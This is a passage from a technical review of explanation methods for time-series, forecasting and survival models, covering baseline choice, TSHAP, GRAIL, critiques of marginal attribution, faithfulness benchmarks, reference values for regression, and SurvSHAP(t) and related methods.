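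With such a baseline, the attributions can sum to almost zero. If the all-zero series scores 0.97 for a class and a real recording scores 0.98, the attributions sum to 0.01, the difference between the two scores. They can't explain why the classifier assigns the recording to that class, since it assigns the all-zero series to the same class. The test covers only one type of classifier, and the share could be different for neural networks.

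The alternatives have problems of their own. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared five replacements, using seven classifiers and 61 datasets:

- the average over all series and all times
- the average series, computed separately for each time point
- random noise matched to the data as a whole
- random noise matched to each time point
- the corresponding stretch of another real series

The overall average and overall noise gave the most faithful attributions for most classifiers. The average series did worst, apparently because it keeps much of the shape that the replacement should erase. Still, most scores were within about 10% of the best for the same classifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend real series as the default replacement because the result is easiest to interpret. It shows how the model distinguishes the explained series from the replacement series. They average over several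 such series, taking each class in turn.

Papadeas and colleagues report better results for the average series, which usually did as well as zeros in their experiments and sometimes better. But for one classifier of hand movements, the average series scored better on one quality test and zeros scored better on the other. Both tests alter the input, so they also need replacement values, and the choice of those values affects which baseline scores better.

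Another option is to change the representation so that zero has a meaning. Rezaei and Liu replace each value of a heart recording with its change from the previous value, so that zero means "no change". For power consumption, they shift each series so that its minimum is zero, which then means that nothing is running. With ResNet on a heartbeat dataset, setting the points highlighted by integrated gradients to zero changed the predicted class for 5% of the recordings in the original view and 100% in the view of changes. The gap was much smaller with a second network, InceptionTime, at 89% and 100%. Setting a point to zero also has a different effect in each view, since setting one change to zero shifts every later value in the original series.

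The choice of baseline also determines what the attributions measure, so the right baseline depends on the purpose. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that detects damage to an airfoil from pressure sensors, using three baselines. The first is all zeros, which here means no aerodynamic load. The second removes each sensor's constant offset but keeps its fluctuations, so the attributions concern the offset. The third keeps each sensor's mean but removes the fluctuations, so the attributions concern the fluctuations.

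### TSHAP: one window against the rest

Le Nguyen and Ifrim designed TSHAP to make Shapley values cheap for long series. At any moment it uses only two features, a window w and everything outside it. A background series b supplies the missing values. The window's Shapley value is

φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x without w) + f(w alone) − f(b) ]

Suppose the model returns 0.90 for the full series, 0.60 when background values replace the window, 0.70 when they replace everything except the window, and 0.50 when they replace the whole series. The window's attribution is then ½ × [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.70 − 0.50)] = 0.25.

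TSHAP slides the window along the series in steps and interpolates the values in between. The experiments used windows a tenth of the series long and steps of five points. TSHAP then divides each window's value by the window's length and gives each time point the average over all windows that contain it. A second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest), keeps the windows whose values exceed 10% of the largest value, merges neighbouring windows into regions and calculates one Shapley value per region. This reduces the credit that spreads to nearby points.

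The paper calls these values exact, which is true for two features. But each window's value is calculated separately, so the values need not add up to the model's output minus the background's score. Suppose a model returns 1 if three separate patterns all occur and 0 otherwise. With a background that scores 0, each pattern's window gets ½, for a total of 1.5. Ordinary Shapley values would give each pattern ⅓, for a total of 1.

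TSHAP's rule for choosing the background is that the model's average output for it should be close to 0.5 in two-class problems, or close to a chosen reference value when the model predicts a number. To test the rule, Le Nguyen and Ifrim wrote a simple program to act as the model. It estimates the frequencies of two bursts in a signal and outputs "positive" if their sum exceeds 60. Because they knew the program's logic, they could work out the correct attributions and compare TSHAP's with them. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and random attributions scored 0.003.

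| Background | Average confidence for the background | Similarity to correct attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Average with classes weighted equally | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| All training series | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Series at the decision boundary | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Zeros did worse than random numbers. However, the test favours the rule, because the "correct" attributions measure each burst's frequency against 30, half the threshold, and so already assume a comparison with the decision boundary. Confidence alone also doesn't determine how well a background works, since three in the table had almost the same confidence but gave very different results.

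With all training series as background, the window version of TSHAP found 98% of the relevant time points, but only 49% of the points it marked were relevant. TSHAP ROI found 78%, and 95% of the points it marked were relevant. On five real datasets, both versions together took about 7 minutes, compared with more than 5 hours for the slowest competitor. The window version had the best average faithfulness, 0.213, but on a wine dataset it scored 0.059, below the 0.154 for random attributions. The faithfulness test sets the most important points to zero, a replacement that the ROCKET test had cast doubt on. So far, TSHAP handles only series with a single channel.

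Changing the background set can alter an explanation even when the series and model stay the same. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) measured this by varying the background set ten times for one series from each of four datasets. Kernel SHAP's attributions changed the most, while TSHAP's were fairly stable.

### GRAIL: generating what is missing

GRAIL replaces a missing region with a generated one. It first divides the series into named regions and describes each with a few readable quantities, such as its level, trend and peak, which are the features. When a feature is missing, GRAIL draws a value for it from a reference group, by default recordings from the normal class. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate curves to fit given conditions, redraws the region to match. The model being explained therefore always receives a complete and, ideally, plausible heartbeat.

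GRAIL computes attributions with Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for features that come in groups. The features of one region always enter together, so their attributions add up to the region's total. Facts about the patient can be scored on the same scale. For a network that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, the patient's age had an average attribution of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex. Age ranked first in 62.5% of 40 cases, which a map of the waveform alone could not have shown.

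Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six datasets. They removed features and checked whether the model's response followed the attribution ranking. They did this once with regenerated regions and once with a cruder replacement that need not resemble real signals. The table gives the rank correlations for three of the datasets.

| Data | GRAIL, regenerated | Best other method, regenerated | GRAIL, crude | Best other method, crude |
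|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| Heartbeats | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

GRAIL scores best on all six datasets when the test regenerates regions, but below the best competing method on all six when it doesn't. Menadjiev and colleagues explain that the second test favors the other methods because it removes features the same way they do. That is fair, but GRAIL has the same advantage in the first test. The heartbeat results are the most persuasive because GRAIL does reasonably well on both tests.

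Regeneration depends on the quality of the generator, and the paper's checks show that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate, particularly on the datasets where GRAIL's attributions score best. The full method takes about 18 seconds per heartbeat. A trained approximation is roughly a thousand times faster, but it lowers the score on heartbeats from 0.87 to 0.56 in the paper's comparison. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help cardiologists.

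## Time series: effects that pass from one moment to another

Even with well-chosen features and a sensible baseline, most methods give each variable one score per moment. These scores can't show the path an effect took, such as when an early value matters only because it changed a later one.

Suppose a patient receives a sedative at one o'clock, the patient's blood pressure has fallen by two, and at three a monitoring model raises an alarm. Let d be the dose and p the pressure:

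p = 100 − 10d + noise

alarm score = 0.02 × (100 − p)

The model uses only the pressure. The average patient receives a dose of 1, has a pressure of 90 and scores 0.2. This patient received a dose of 3, has a pressure of 70 and scores 0.6, so an explanation has to divide up a difference of 0.4.

SHAP's usual shortcut ignores the link between dose and pressure. Changing the dose alone never changes the score, so the dose gets 0 and the pressure gets 0.4. If replacement values must fit the known ones, the dose and the pressure each get 0.2. A known dose of 3 implies a pressure of about 70, so the expected score is already 0.6 before the pressure is known. The dose therefore adds 0.4 when it is added before the pressure and nothing when it is added after, which averages to 0.2.

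The first answer correctly describes what the model uses, but it leaves out the dose, which a doctor would reconsider to prevent the next alarm. The second includes the dose but does not show how it acted. If the noise is small, a model that used the dose and ignored the pressure would get almost the same pair of numbers.

### A criterion based on graphs

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that attribution fails in general for time series models. It concerns global explanations, which average attribution scores over many inputs.

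The argument starts from a graph of the trained model. An arrow runs from an input value to a forecast if that value still carries information about the forecast once one knows all the other inputs and forecasts. In the hospital example, the pressure has an arrow to the alarm score and the dose has none. An attribution method also produces a graph, if one draws an arrow for every input whose average score exceeds some threshold. The paper calls an explanation DAG-faithful when the two graphs imply the same conditional independencies. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point.)

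The paper reduces this to two conditions:

- Two models that agree on all data that can occur must get the same attributions.
- An input must get zero if it is independent of the output given all the other inputs.

The proof against marginal methods uses a score that looks at one input at a time:

Φ = average of | E[f | x₁] − E[f] |

The early value is x₁, and the later value is x₂ = δx₁ + noise. One model, f₁ = βx₂, uses only the later value. Another, f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁, uses both. If M is the average distance of x₁ from its mean, Φ equals |βδ| × M for f₁ and |βδ + γ| × M for f₂. The two values of Φ are equal when γ = −2βδ, so no threshold on Φ can separate the two models. In the hospital example, f₂ would also subtract 0.4 for each unit of the drug. An extra unit would then lower the expected score by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.2, but Φ would be the same in both cases because it doesn't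 depend on the sign.

The proof against gradient methods removes the noise, so that x₂ always equals δx₁, and adds a third model, f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The term in brackets is zero for every input that can occur, so f₃ and f₁ give the same output on all of them. But the gradient of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −γδ, so gradient methods assign importance to the early value under f₃ and not under f₁.

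The experiments apply eleven methods to these three formulas. The table shows the early value's score for six of the methods. TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to time series. FIT measures how much observing a value shifts the model's predictions, using a generator to fill in the missing values. Dynamask learns which parts of a series it can blur without changing the model's output.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
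|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only Dynamask gets all three right, and only because the paper counts 0.01 as detecting the early value under f₂. The paper counts the same 0.01 as an error when another method, TS-MULE, gives it under f₁.

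### What a defender of attribution can answer

Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both assigned exactly zero credit to the early value under f₁, the chain that the critique is about. The proof doesn't apply to these methods because they don't process inputs one at a time. The paper also sketches a proof that SHAP credits the early value in such a chain however it fills in missing values. For the usual shortcut, both the paper's own experiment and the hospital example contradict this.

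The right answer for f₃ depends on what the user wants to know. If the hospital started giving a second drug that keeps the pressure up, dose and pressure would no longer move together, and f₃ would behave differently from f₁. Someone checking whether the model is safe to use in a new ward would therefore want a warning that f₃ is sensitive to the dose, while someone who cares only about patients like the past ones would not.

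The definition of the graph also has a problem when there is no noise. If the dose determines the pressure exactly, the pressure adds no information beyond the dose. Under the paper's rule, the pressure then has no arrow either, so the graph is empty even though the model computes its output from the pressure. The paper includes the pressure's arrow despite this rule.

More importantly, the graph has arrows only from inputs to forecasts, so it can't include an arrow from dose to pressure. A DAG-faithful explanation of the alarm would therefore omit the dose. The paper proposes reporting a number for every combination of source variable, target variable and time lag, but these numbers would also miss the effect of dose on pressure. Showing the whole chain from dose to pressure to alarm requires a second model that describes how patients respond to the drug, because probing the alarm model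 can't provide that information.

The critique is still right that some methods, including ShapTime, mix direct and indirect influence in a single score, but it doesn't offer a replacement. The paper describes finding a method that meets both conditions as the central open problem.

### The right moment but the wrong variable

The best-known early test of explanation methods on time series is Ismail, Gunady and colleagues' *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They generated 70 datasets, most with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They filled each series with noise or an artificial signal, then typically raised the values in a chosen block for one class and lowered them for the other. They therefore knew where the useful information was.

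The researchers trained several kinds of neural network and kept those with more than 95% accuracy. The explanations usually picked out the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable at those steps, relevant or not. When the same data was given to an image network, which treats the series as a picture, the explanations separated the variables much better. The researchers could not explain the difference mathematically.

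Their remedy scores time and variables separately. It blanks out one time step, measures how much the whole saliency map changes, and repeats this for every step. For the steps that change the map most, it then blanks out one variable at a time and measures the change again. The final score is the product of the two changes.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 when a method ranks all the truly useful points above the rest. For gradient saliency on one type of network, the remedy raised the AUPRC from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Both scores are still low, and the remedy makes the calculation take much longer.

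Ismail and colleagues also cast doubt on a popular check, which removes the top-ranked points and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The methods that produced the steepest fall often had the lowest precision and recall.

### Fourteen methods in intensive care

A model that monitors a patient makes a new prediction every few minutes, and each prediction needs its own explanation. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 explanation methods to a model that estimates whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours, using 231 measurements taken every five minutes for a week. An attribution map for one prediction has an entry for each measurement at each of the 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 entries. Maps for every prediction would contain about 939 million numbers per patient, and there is no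 agreed way to combine the maps.

Maps for predictions five minutes apart differed sharply, although the patient's condition would hardly have changed. Gradient and SHAP-based methods assigned most of the importance to the current moment and almost none to earlier ones. Some removal-based maps assigned importance to measurements taken after the prediction, which must be wrong because the network's design prevents it from using later values.

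An explanation that assigns almost no importance to earlier time steps could still be correct, however. If the latest blood pressure and lactate level sum up what came before, the network can use them alone, just as the alarm model does not use the dose.

Yadav and Subbian favour Dynamask and ExtremalMask, another method that learns a mask. Both gave smoother maps, with higher scores shortly before circulatory failure began. But Dynamask's training penalises abrupt changes, so its smoothness isn't evidence of faithfulness. Yadav and Subbian also judged the maps by eye, on two patients. The maps from adjacent predictions came from periods when the patients were already in circulatory failure, but the model's task is to predict failure in patients who aren't.

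### When opposite effects cancel

Many numerical tests remove all the top-ranked points at once and measure how much the prediction changes, which ignores the direction of each point's effect.

If one point raises the predicted probability by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.30, a method that correctly ranks these two first scores 0, because removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. A method that picks two minor points, each raising the probability by 0.05, scores 0.10.

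Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose removing the points one at a time and adding up the changes regardless of sign. The first method then scores 0.60 and the second still scores 0.10. Their measure, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), is

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

where xₖ is the series without its k top-ranked points, F gives the class probabilities, and the double bars add up the absolute changes across classes.

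They compared the old and new measures on a model that predicts deaths from hospital records:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with sign | 85.5% | 0.248 |
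| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Removing only points that push the prediction in the same direction is enough to move integrated gradients from unremarkable to best on the old measure. On the new measure, it beats the newer mask-based methods whether or not the removed points are restricted in this way. Dynamask scored 0.052 in the same experiment. Jang and colleagues found that mask methods tend to give zero importance to points that work against the prediction.

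The paper's own method, TIMING, changes the path that integrated gradients follows. It keeps random stretches of the series at their real values instead of scaling the whole series up from zero, so the model receives inputs closer to real ones. The attributions no longer add up to a fixed total. The gain over plain integrated gradients is small on the hospital records but large on boiler-fault data, where the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578.

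CPD isn't neutral either, because it counts every swing in the prediction. A method can inflate its score by alternating between points that raise and lower the output. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and tell users not to order points by sign. Integrated gradients kept its lead over ExtremalMask when masked points were replaced with averages instead of zeros (0.243 against 0.154 with 10% of the points masked).

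### TimeX++ and TimeSAE

Two papers from 2026 train a separate network to produce the explanations. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends TimeX++, the successor to TimeX. One part of the method learns to keep as little of the series as possible, and another fills in the rest so that the result looks realistic and gets the same prediction. The table gives AUPRC on four artificial datasets and one set of heart recordings.

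| Dataset | What distinguishes the classes | Integrated gradients | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | Direction and spacing of spikes | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | Order of rising and falling stretches | 0.576 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | The same, spread over several variables | 0.330 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | A quiet stretch within noise | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
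| ECG | Heart rhythm | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

Zheng and colleagues masked the top 10% of points in five real datasets. TimeX++ ranked best on average, but the test removed these points all at once and didn't include TIMING.

The extended version can also generate counterfactuals, which are altered series that change the prediction. On the heart recordings it altered about 8% of the values and reached the desired class 85% of the time. An older method, CoMTE, always succeeded but altered the whole recording.

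*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each series with a few "concepts" from a large dictionary and then reconstructs the series from them. Switching off a concept and reconstructing the series shows how much the prediction depended on that concept. In explaining a transformer model, TimeSAE had an AUPRC of 0.950 on heart recordings, compared with 0.925 for TimeX++, and 0.741 on electricity transformer data, compared with 0.714. When trained on one set of electricity transformer data and applied to another, TimeSAE scored 0.641 and TimeX++ scored 0.628.

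The faithfulness score is the squared change in the model's output after removing the relevant concepts. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five datasets, but CounTS scored higher on heart recordings (1.86 against 1.78) and long jumpers' movements (1.89 against 1.86). The score compares the redrawn series with the original, so errors in the redrawing can also raise it. Integrated gradients came last in this comparison, although it came close to the top in Jang and colleagues' tests.

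Scores from different papers can't be combined into a single ranking. TimeX++ scores 0.660 in Zheng and colleagues' paper and 0.925 in Oublal and colleagues', while integrated gradients scores 0.418 and 0.788. Both papers call their dataset "ECG", but the first lists 92,511 recordings of 360 points each and the second lists 3,000 of 140 points.

The ranking of methods can also change between datasets within the same paper. *NVExplain* (2026) tested explanations of forecasts by replacing the top-ranked past values with averages. On electricity transformer data, TimeSHAP passed for 99.1% of the forecast steps and integrated gradients for 83.8%. On influenza data, TimeSHAP passed for 44.4% and integrated gradients for 76.1%.

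### Data with planted answers

Researchers rely on artificial data to test explanations because nobody knows which points a network used in a real recording. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) standardises the procedure. It generates a background signal, inserts a short pattern that determines the class, and records its location. An explanation scores well if it highlights that location.

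As with regions that people mark in photos, the network may have relied on only part of the pattern or on something else. In one test set in *AnchorMoE* (2026), the last variable shifts slightly by an amount that depends on the class, but the answer key omits this shift. An explanation would therefore lose marks for correctly showing that a network used it.

The two kinds of test can therefore favour different methods. On the artificial Switch-Feature dataset, Jang and colleagues found that ContraLSP recovered far more of the planted points than TIMING (recall of 0.851 against 0.434), but TIMING had the better CPD (0.208 against 0.158). The tests on real heart recordings have a similar limitation, because TimeSAE's explanations are scored against the QRS complex whether or not the network relied on it.

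Planted patterns are also simpler than many real signals. They usually occupy a short, clearly marked stretch, while a real recording may differ in its rhythm or average level throughout. Ismail and colleagues generate each series first and add the planted constant afterwards, so raising the value at one step, such as step 20, has no effect on the next. A method could score perfectly on such data and still mishandle effects that pass from one moment to another, as in the example of the drug and the blood pressure.

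*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* outlines a more suitable test, which is to simulate series in which some variables affect later ones, train a model on them, and count the wrong arrows in each explanation. This works well when the model is a linear formula with known coefficients. For a neural network, the test has to use the arrows in the simulation in place of the ones the network learned. If the network learned the wrong ones, an explanation that reported them faithfully would again score worse.

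## Numbers, forecasts and survival curves

Many models predict a quantity, such as a heart rate or tomorrow's electricity demand, instead of a class. A quantity has no decision boundary, so anyone who asks why a prediction is so high must also decide what to compare it with. But the attributions are in units that people understand, such as euros or beats per minute.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as

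price = 3,000 × area + 20,000 × rooms + 40,000

with the area in square metres. A house with 120 square metres and 5 rooms costs 500,000. For a formula this simple, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference from the comparison house.

| Comparison house | Its price | Difference to explain | Area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
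| Average house: 80 m², 3 rooms | 340,000 | 160,000 | +120,000 | +40,000 |
| Similar house: 120 m², 4 rooms | 480,000 | 20,000 | 0 | +20,000 |
| Smaller house: 100 m², 7 rooms | 480,000 | 20,000 | +60,000 | −40,000 |
| All features set to zero | 40,000 | 460,000 | +360,000 | +100,000 |

Every row uses the same model and method. Someone who wonders why the house costs more than most needs the comparison with the average house. Someone choosing between this house and a similar one with four rooms needs to know that the extra room costs 20,000 and that area contributes nothing because both houses are the same size. The zero row comes from a careless default and compares the house with one that has zero rooms, which doesn't exist.

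### Choosing the reference value

Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should supply the reference value, meaning the output to compare the prediction with, as part of the question. If f is the model and ỹ the reference value, the function to explain is

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

Shapley values and integrated gradients also need a reference input for which g is zero, and there can be many. In the table, two different houses cost 480,000, and they lead to different explanations of the same 20,000. One can average over several such houses, but this takes more computation. When ỹ lies between zero and the prediction, one can instead keep the old baseline and explain max(0, g(x)), though this changes the function slightly.

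In one example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 at an auction, and the item sells for the higher bid. With a reference value of 0, the Shapley values are 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower one, since either alone would have bought the item. If the seller would have refused anything under 1,000, the amount to explain is only the 100 above that price, and the higher bidder gets all of it.

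Subtracting the reference value isn't enough for layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. The subtraction only changes a constant in the last layer, and the method leaves such constants unexplained. Letzgus and colleagues suggest either training a surrogate network to predict g(x) directly or rewriting the last two layers of the existing network without changing what it computes.

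The rewriting takes the reference value out of the largest internal signals first. In effect, it caps all the signals at one level, which it chooses so that the remainder adds up to g(x). A small network can compute the auction price from two signals, the sum of the bids (2,000) and their difference (200), each with weight ½:

½ × 2,000 + ½ × 200 = 1,100

With a reference value of 1,000, the cap is 100, and the remainder is

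½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

The difference between the bidders accounted for 9% of the original output but accounts for half of what is left, so the explanation can now reflect it.

On five small datasets, Letzgus and colleagues compared both solutions with Shapley values for the same reference values. The strongest simple alternative was rescaling the ordinary explanation to the new total. Compared with this, rewriting the layers reduced the error by about 22% and retraining reduced it by about 17%. These gains are useful, but large errors can remain. For the highest reference value on the Boston housing data, the rewritten network's explanations still had 61% of the error of random attributions.

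### Ages from faces and energies of molecules

Letzgus and colleagues trained a network on about 20,000 photos to estimate people's ages, and explained its estimates relative to ages 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, the comparison with age 10 highlights the whole face, which isn't very informative, while the comparison with age 80 highlights mainly the area around the eyes. For a baby in a hat, the hat gains importance as the reference age rises, possibly because the network processes it like white hair. A classifier trained to separate people over 50 from younger ones has only one boundary, so its explanations can't show how the important features change with the reference age.

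These three photos were judged by eye, but the molecular example includes numerical results. Its network predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. Chemists expect the bonds to account for most of this energy, with double bonds contributing more than single ones. With a reference value of zero, the explanations attributed most of the energy to the atoms, and the bonds were hard to tell apart. Letzgus and colleagues then used a typical energy per atom as the reference value and retrained the network. In a heatmap of paracetamol, the double bond and the ring then stood out, and averages over 100 molecules showed the same shift from atoms to bonds.

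They also stretched one carbon–oxygen bond in another molecule. The retrained network's heatmap changed clearly around that bond, while the original network's hardly changed. But the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one 2.46, 70% more. The clearer heatmap therefore explains a prediction that the original network didn't make. This is the main risk of retraining, and Letzgus and colleagues recommend rewriting the layers instead where the network's design makes that possible.

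Letzgus and colleagues also advise against applying explanation methods for classifiers unchanged to models that predict quantities, though they accept that the unmodified methods sometimes give useful results. We read this mainly as a warning against accepting a tool's built-in baseline without noticing that it determines the comparison. SHAP needs no modification to explain a price in euros if the user picks sensible comparison houses.

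### Forecasts with many steps

An hourly forecast of the next 24 hours consists of 24 quantities, each with its own explanation. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate attribution for every combination of input time, input variable and forecast step. On one of its datasets, the model reads 14 weather measurements at 24 hourly steps and predicts the temperature at each of the next 24 hours. A single forecast therefore has 14 × 24 = 336 inputs and 336 × 24 = 8,064 attributions. A model that forecast all 14 measurements would need 112,896 attributions.

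Shapley values for forecasts are easier to compute than to interpret. To estimate them, TempShap starts with every input at its training average, restores the real values one by one in a random order, and records how the forecast error changes. It then repeats the process in reverse order. One order takes 337 runs of the model, and each run returns all 24 forecast steps at once, so a longer forecast needs no more runs. For a linear forecasting model, one order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values.

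People usually average the attributions to make them readable, but the average can hide a change of direction. Suppose a shop's model predicts that a promotion will raise sales by 30 units this week and lower them by 30 next week, because customers will have stocked up. The promotion's average attribution is zero, which is correct for a manager who orders stock once a fortnight but would mislead one who orders weekly. Averaging the absolute values gives 30, which shows that the promotion matters but not that its effect reverses. TempShap's summaries have this limitation because they average absolute values.

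Averages over the input times have a similar problem. In the weather data, the average position of the important inputs was close to the middle of the 24-hour window for all three models. Most of the profiles were nearly flat, but profiles that peaked in the middle hours would have given a similar average.

The ranking of variables can also depend on the forecast step. Zhao and colleagues ranked the variables by their total importance up to each step and checked when the ranking came close to its final order. For the weather data, this took 16 steps with one neural network and 17 with another, but 2 with a linear model. For the two neural networks, an explanation of just the first few hours would have ranked the variables differently from an explanation of the whole forecast.

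By default, TempShap explains the forecast's squared error, not the forecast. Suppose the model predicts 15 degrees with all inputs at their averages and 20 degrees with their actual values. An ordinary explanation accounts for the 5-degree difference. If the temperature turns out to be 22, the squared error falls from 49 to 4, so TempShap's attributions sum to +45. If it turns out to be 10, the squared error rises from 25 to 100, and they sum to −75, even though the forecast is the same. The attributions are useful for finding out which inputs helped, but they can't be computed until the outcome is known, and they are in squared degrees.

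### Prediction intervals

Many forecasts come with a range, such as "between 460,000 and 540,000 with 80% probability". A classifier's score gives some indication of how confident the model is, but a predicted price doesn't. According to Letzgus and colleagues, how to combine a prediction and its uncertainty in one explanation is an open question.

Existing methods can explain the lower end, the upper end and the width of a predicted range separately. Suppose nobody has inspected the roof of a house, and this lowers the bottom of the range by 20,000 and raises the top by 20,000. The roof's attribution is zero for the midpoint and +40,000 for the width. Someone who sees only an explanation of the midpoint would conclude that the roof is irrelevant, although inspecting it might be the best way to narrow the range.

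With Shapley values or integrated gradients and a fixed baseline, a feature's attribution for the interval's width is its attribution for the upper end minus its attribution for the lower end. This is easy to calculate, but the number of attributions doubles. It would rise from 8,064 to 16,128 for the 24-hour weather forecast above.

### Survival models

Survival models predict the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. Some of their training records give only a minimum for that time. For example, if a patient is still alive when a three-year study ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived for more than three years. Statisticians call such records censored. Dropping them would make survival look shorter than it is, so survival models use the partial information.

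A survival model usually outputs a survival curve S(t), the probability that the event happens later than time t. Another common output is the hazard h(t), the rate at which the event happens at time t among those who haven't had it yet. Adding up the hazard from time 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The best-known survival model, the Cox model, assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)

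The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for everyone, and each feature multiplies it by a factor that stays constant over time. With a coefficient of 0.7, for example, one extra unit of the feature roughly doubles the hazard.

The choice of output affects the explanation even in this simple model. Suppose a risk factor doubles the hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 per year. Its relative effect on the hazard is constant, but it lowers the probability of survival by 9 percentage points after one year, 24 after five years and 12 after twenty years, when few people in either group are still alive. A chart of the effect on survival therefore rises and then falls, even though the risk factor is equally dangerous throughout.

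### SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t)

*SurvLIME* (2020) adapts LIME to survival models by replacing LIME's linear surrogate with a Cox model. It fits the Cox model so that its cumulative hazards are as close as possible to the original model's for patients similar to the one in question. The Cox model's coefficients are the explanation. *SurvLIMEpy* (2023) provides SurvLIME as a Python package and describes the method as the first way to interpret black-box survival models.

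SurvLIME uses the whole survival curve in its calculation but returns only one number per feature. It also assumes, like the Cox model, that each feature's effect is constant over time. A single coefficient therefore can't show that a treatment is dangerous in the first month and beneficial afterwards.

Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, instead calculate Shapley values for the survival curve at each time point. Every feature gets its own curve, and at any time t the features' values add up to the difference between the patient's predicted survival and the average prediction. To rank the features, SurvSHAP(t) takes the absolute value of each curve and adds it up over time. (There is also a method called SurvSHAP, without the "t". As *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) explains, it applies ordinary SHAP to groups of patients with similar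 predicted survival.)

To test SurvSHAP(t), Krzyziński and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with a variable whose effect reverses over time, then trained a Cox model and a random survival forest. They counted how often a variable's attribution curve was positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5%. For the reversing variable, this happened in 95% of cases with the forest and never with the Cox model, which can't represent such an effect. SurvSHAP(t) had correctly shown a difference between the models. However, a variable that was almost pure noise also changed sign in 48% of cases with the forest, because a change of sign means little when the attributions are close to zero.

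They also compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME on two simulated datasets, using Cox models, for which they could calculate a true ranking of the features. The rank correlations with the true ranking were 0.92 for SurvSHAP(t) and 0.76 for SurvLIME on one dataset, and 0.75 and 0.45 on the other. This is a poor result for SurvLIME because it explains a model by approximating it with a Cox model, and the models here were already Cox models.

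SurvSHAP(t) may score lower on the other dataset partly because it uses different reference values from the true ranking. The true ranking multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, which compares the case with one where every feature is zero. SurvSHAP(t) compares it with the average case. The two comparisons nearly coincide in the dataset with the higher scores, because its features average zero, but they differ more in the other dataset.

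In a real dataset of 299 heart failure patients in Pakistan, two features were clearly the most important to the forest overall: ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) and serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function). SurvSHAP(t) ranked one of these two first 260 times. For a Cox model trained on the same patients, SurvLIME most often ranked serum sodium first, although sodium was the third least important of the eight features.

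### Gradient methods for deep survival models

SurvSHAP(t) runs the model many times, which is slow for large networks. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) extends gradient saliency, integrated gradients and related methods to survival networks by applying them at each time point. Its main proposal, GradSHAP(t), approximates SurvSHAP(t) by averaging integrated gradients computed with many randomly chosen patients as baselines.

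Averaging predictions over patients and predicting for an average patient give different baselines. Suppose a model's yearly hazard is 0.1 for half the patients, 0.5 for the other half, and 0.3 for a patient with average features. After five years, the average predicted survival is 34%, but the average patient's predicted survival is 22%. A patient with a predicted survival of 30% is below the first baseline and above the second, so the attributions must sum to −4 percentage points with the first and +8 with the second. A baseline of zeros is usually worse than either. Langbein and colleagues point out that a laboratory value of zero can itself indicate a serious medical condition.

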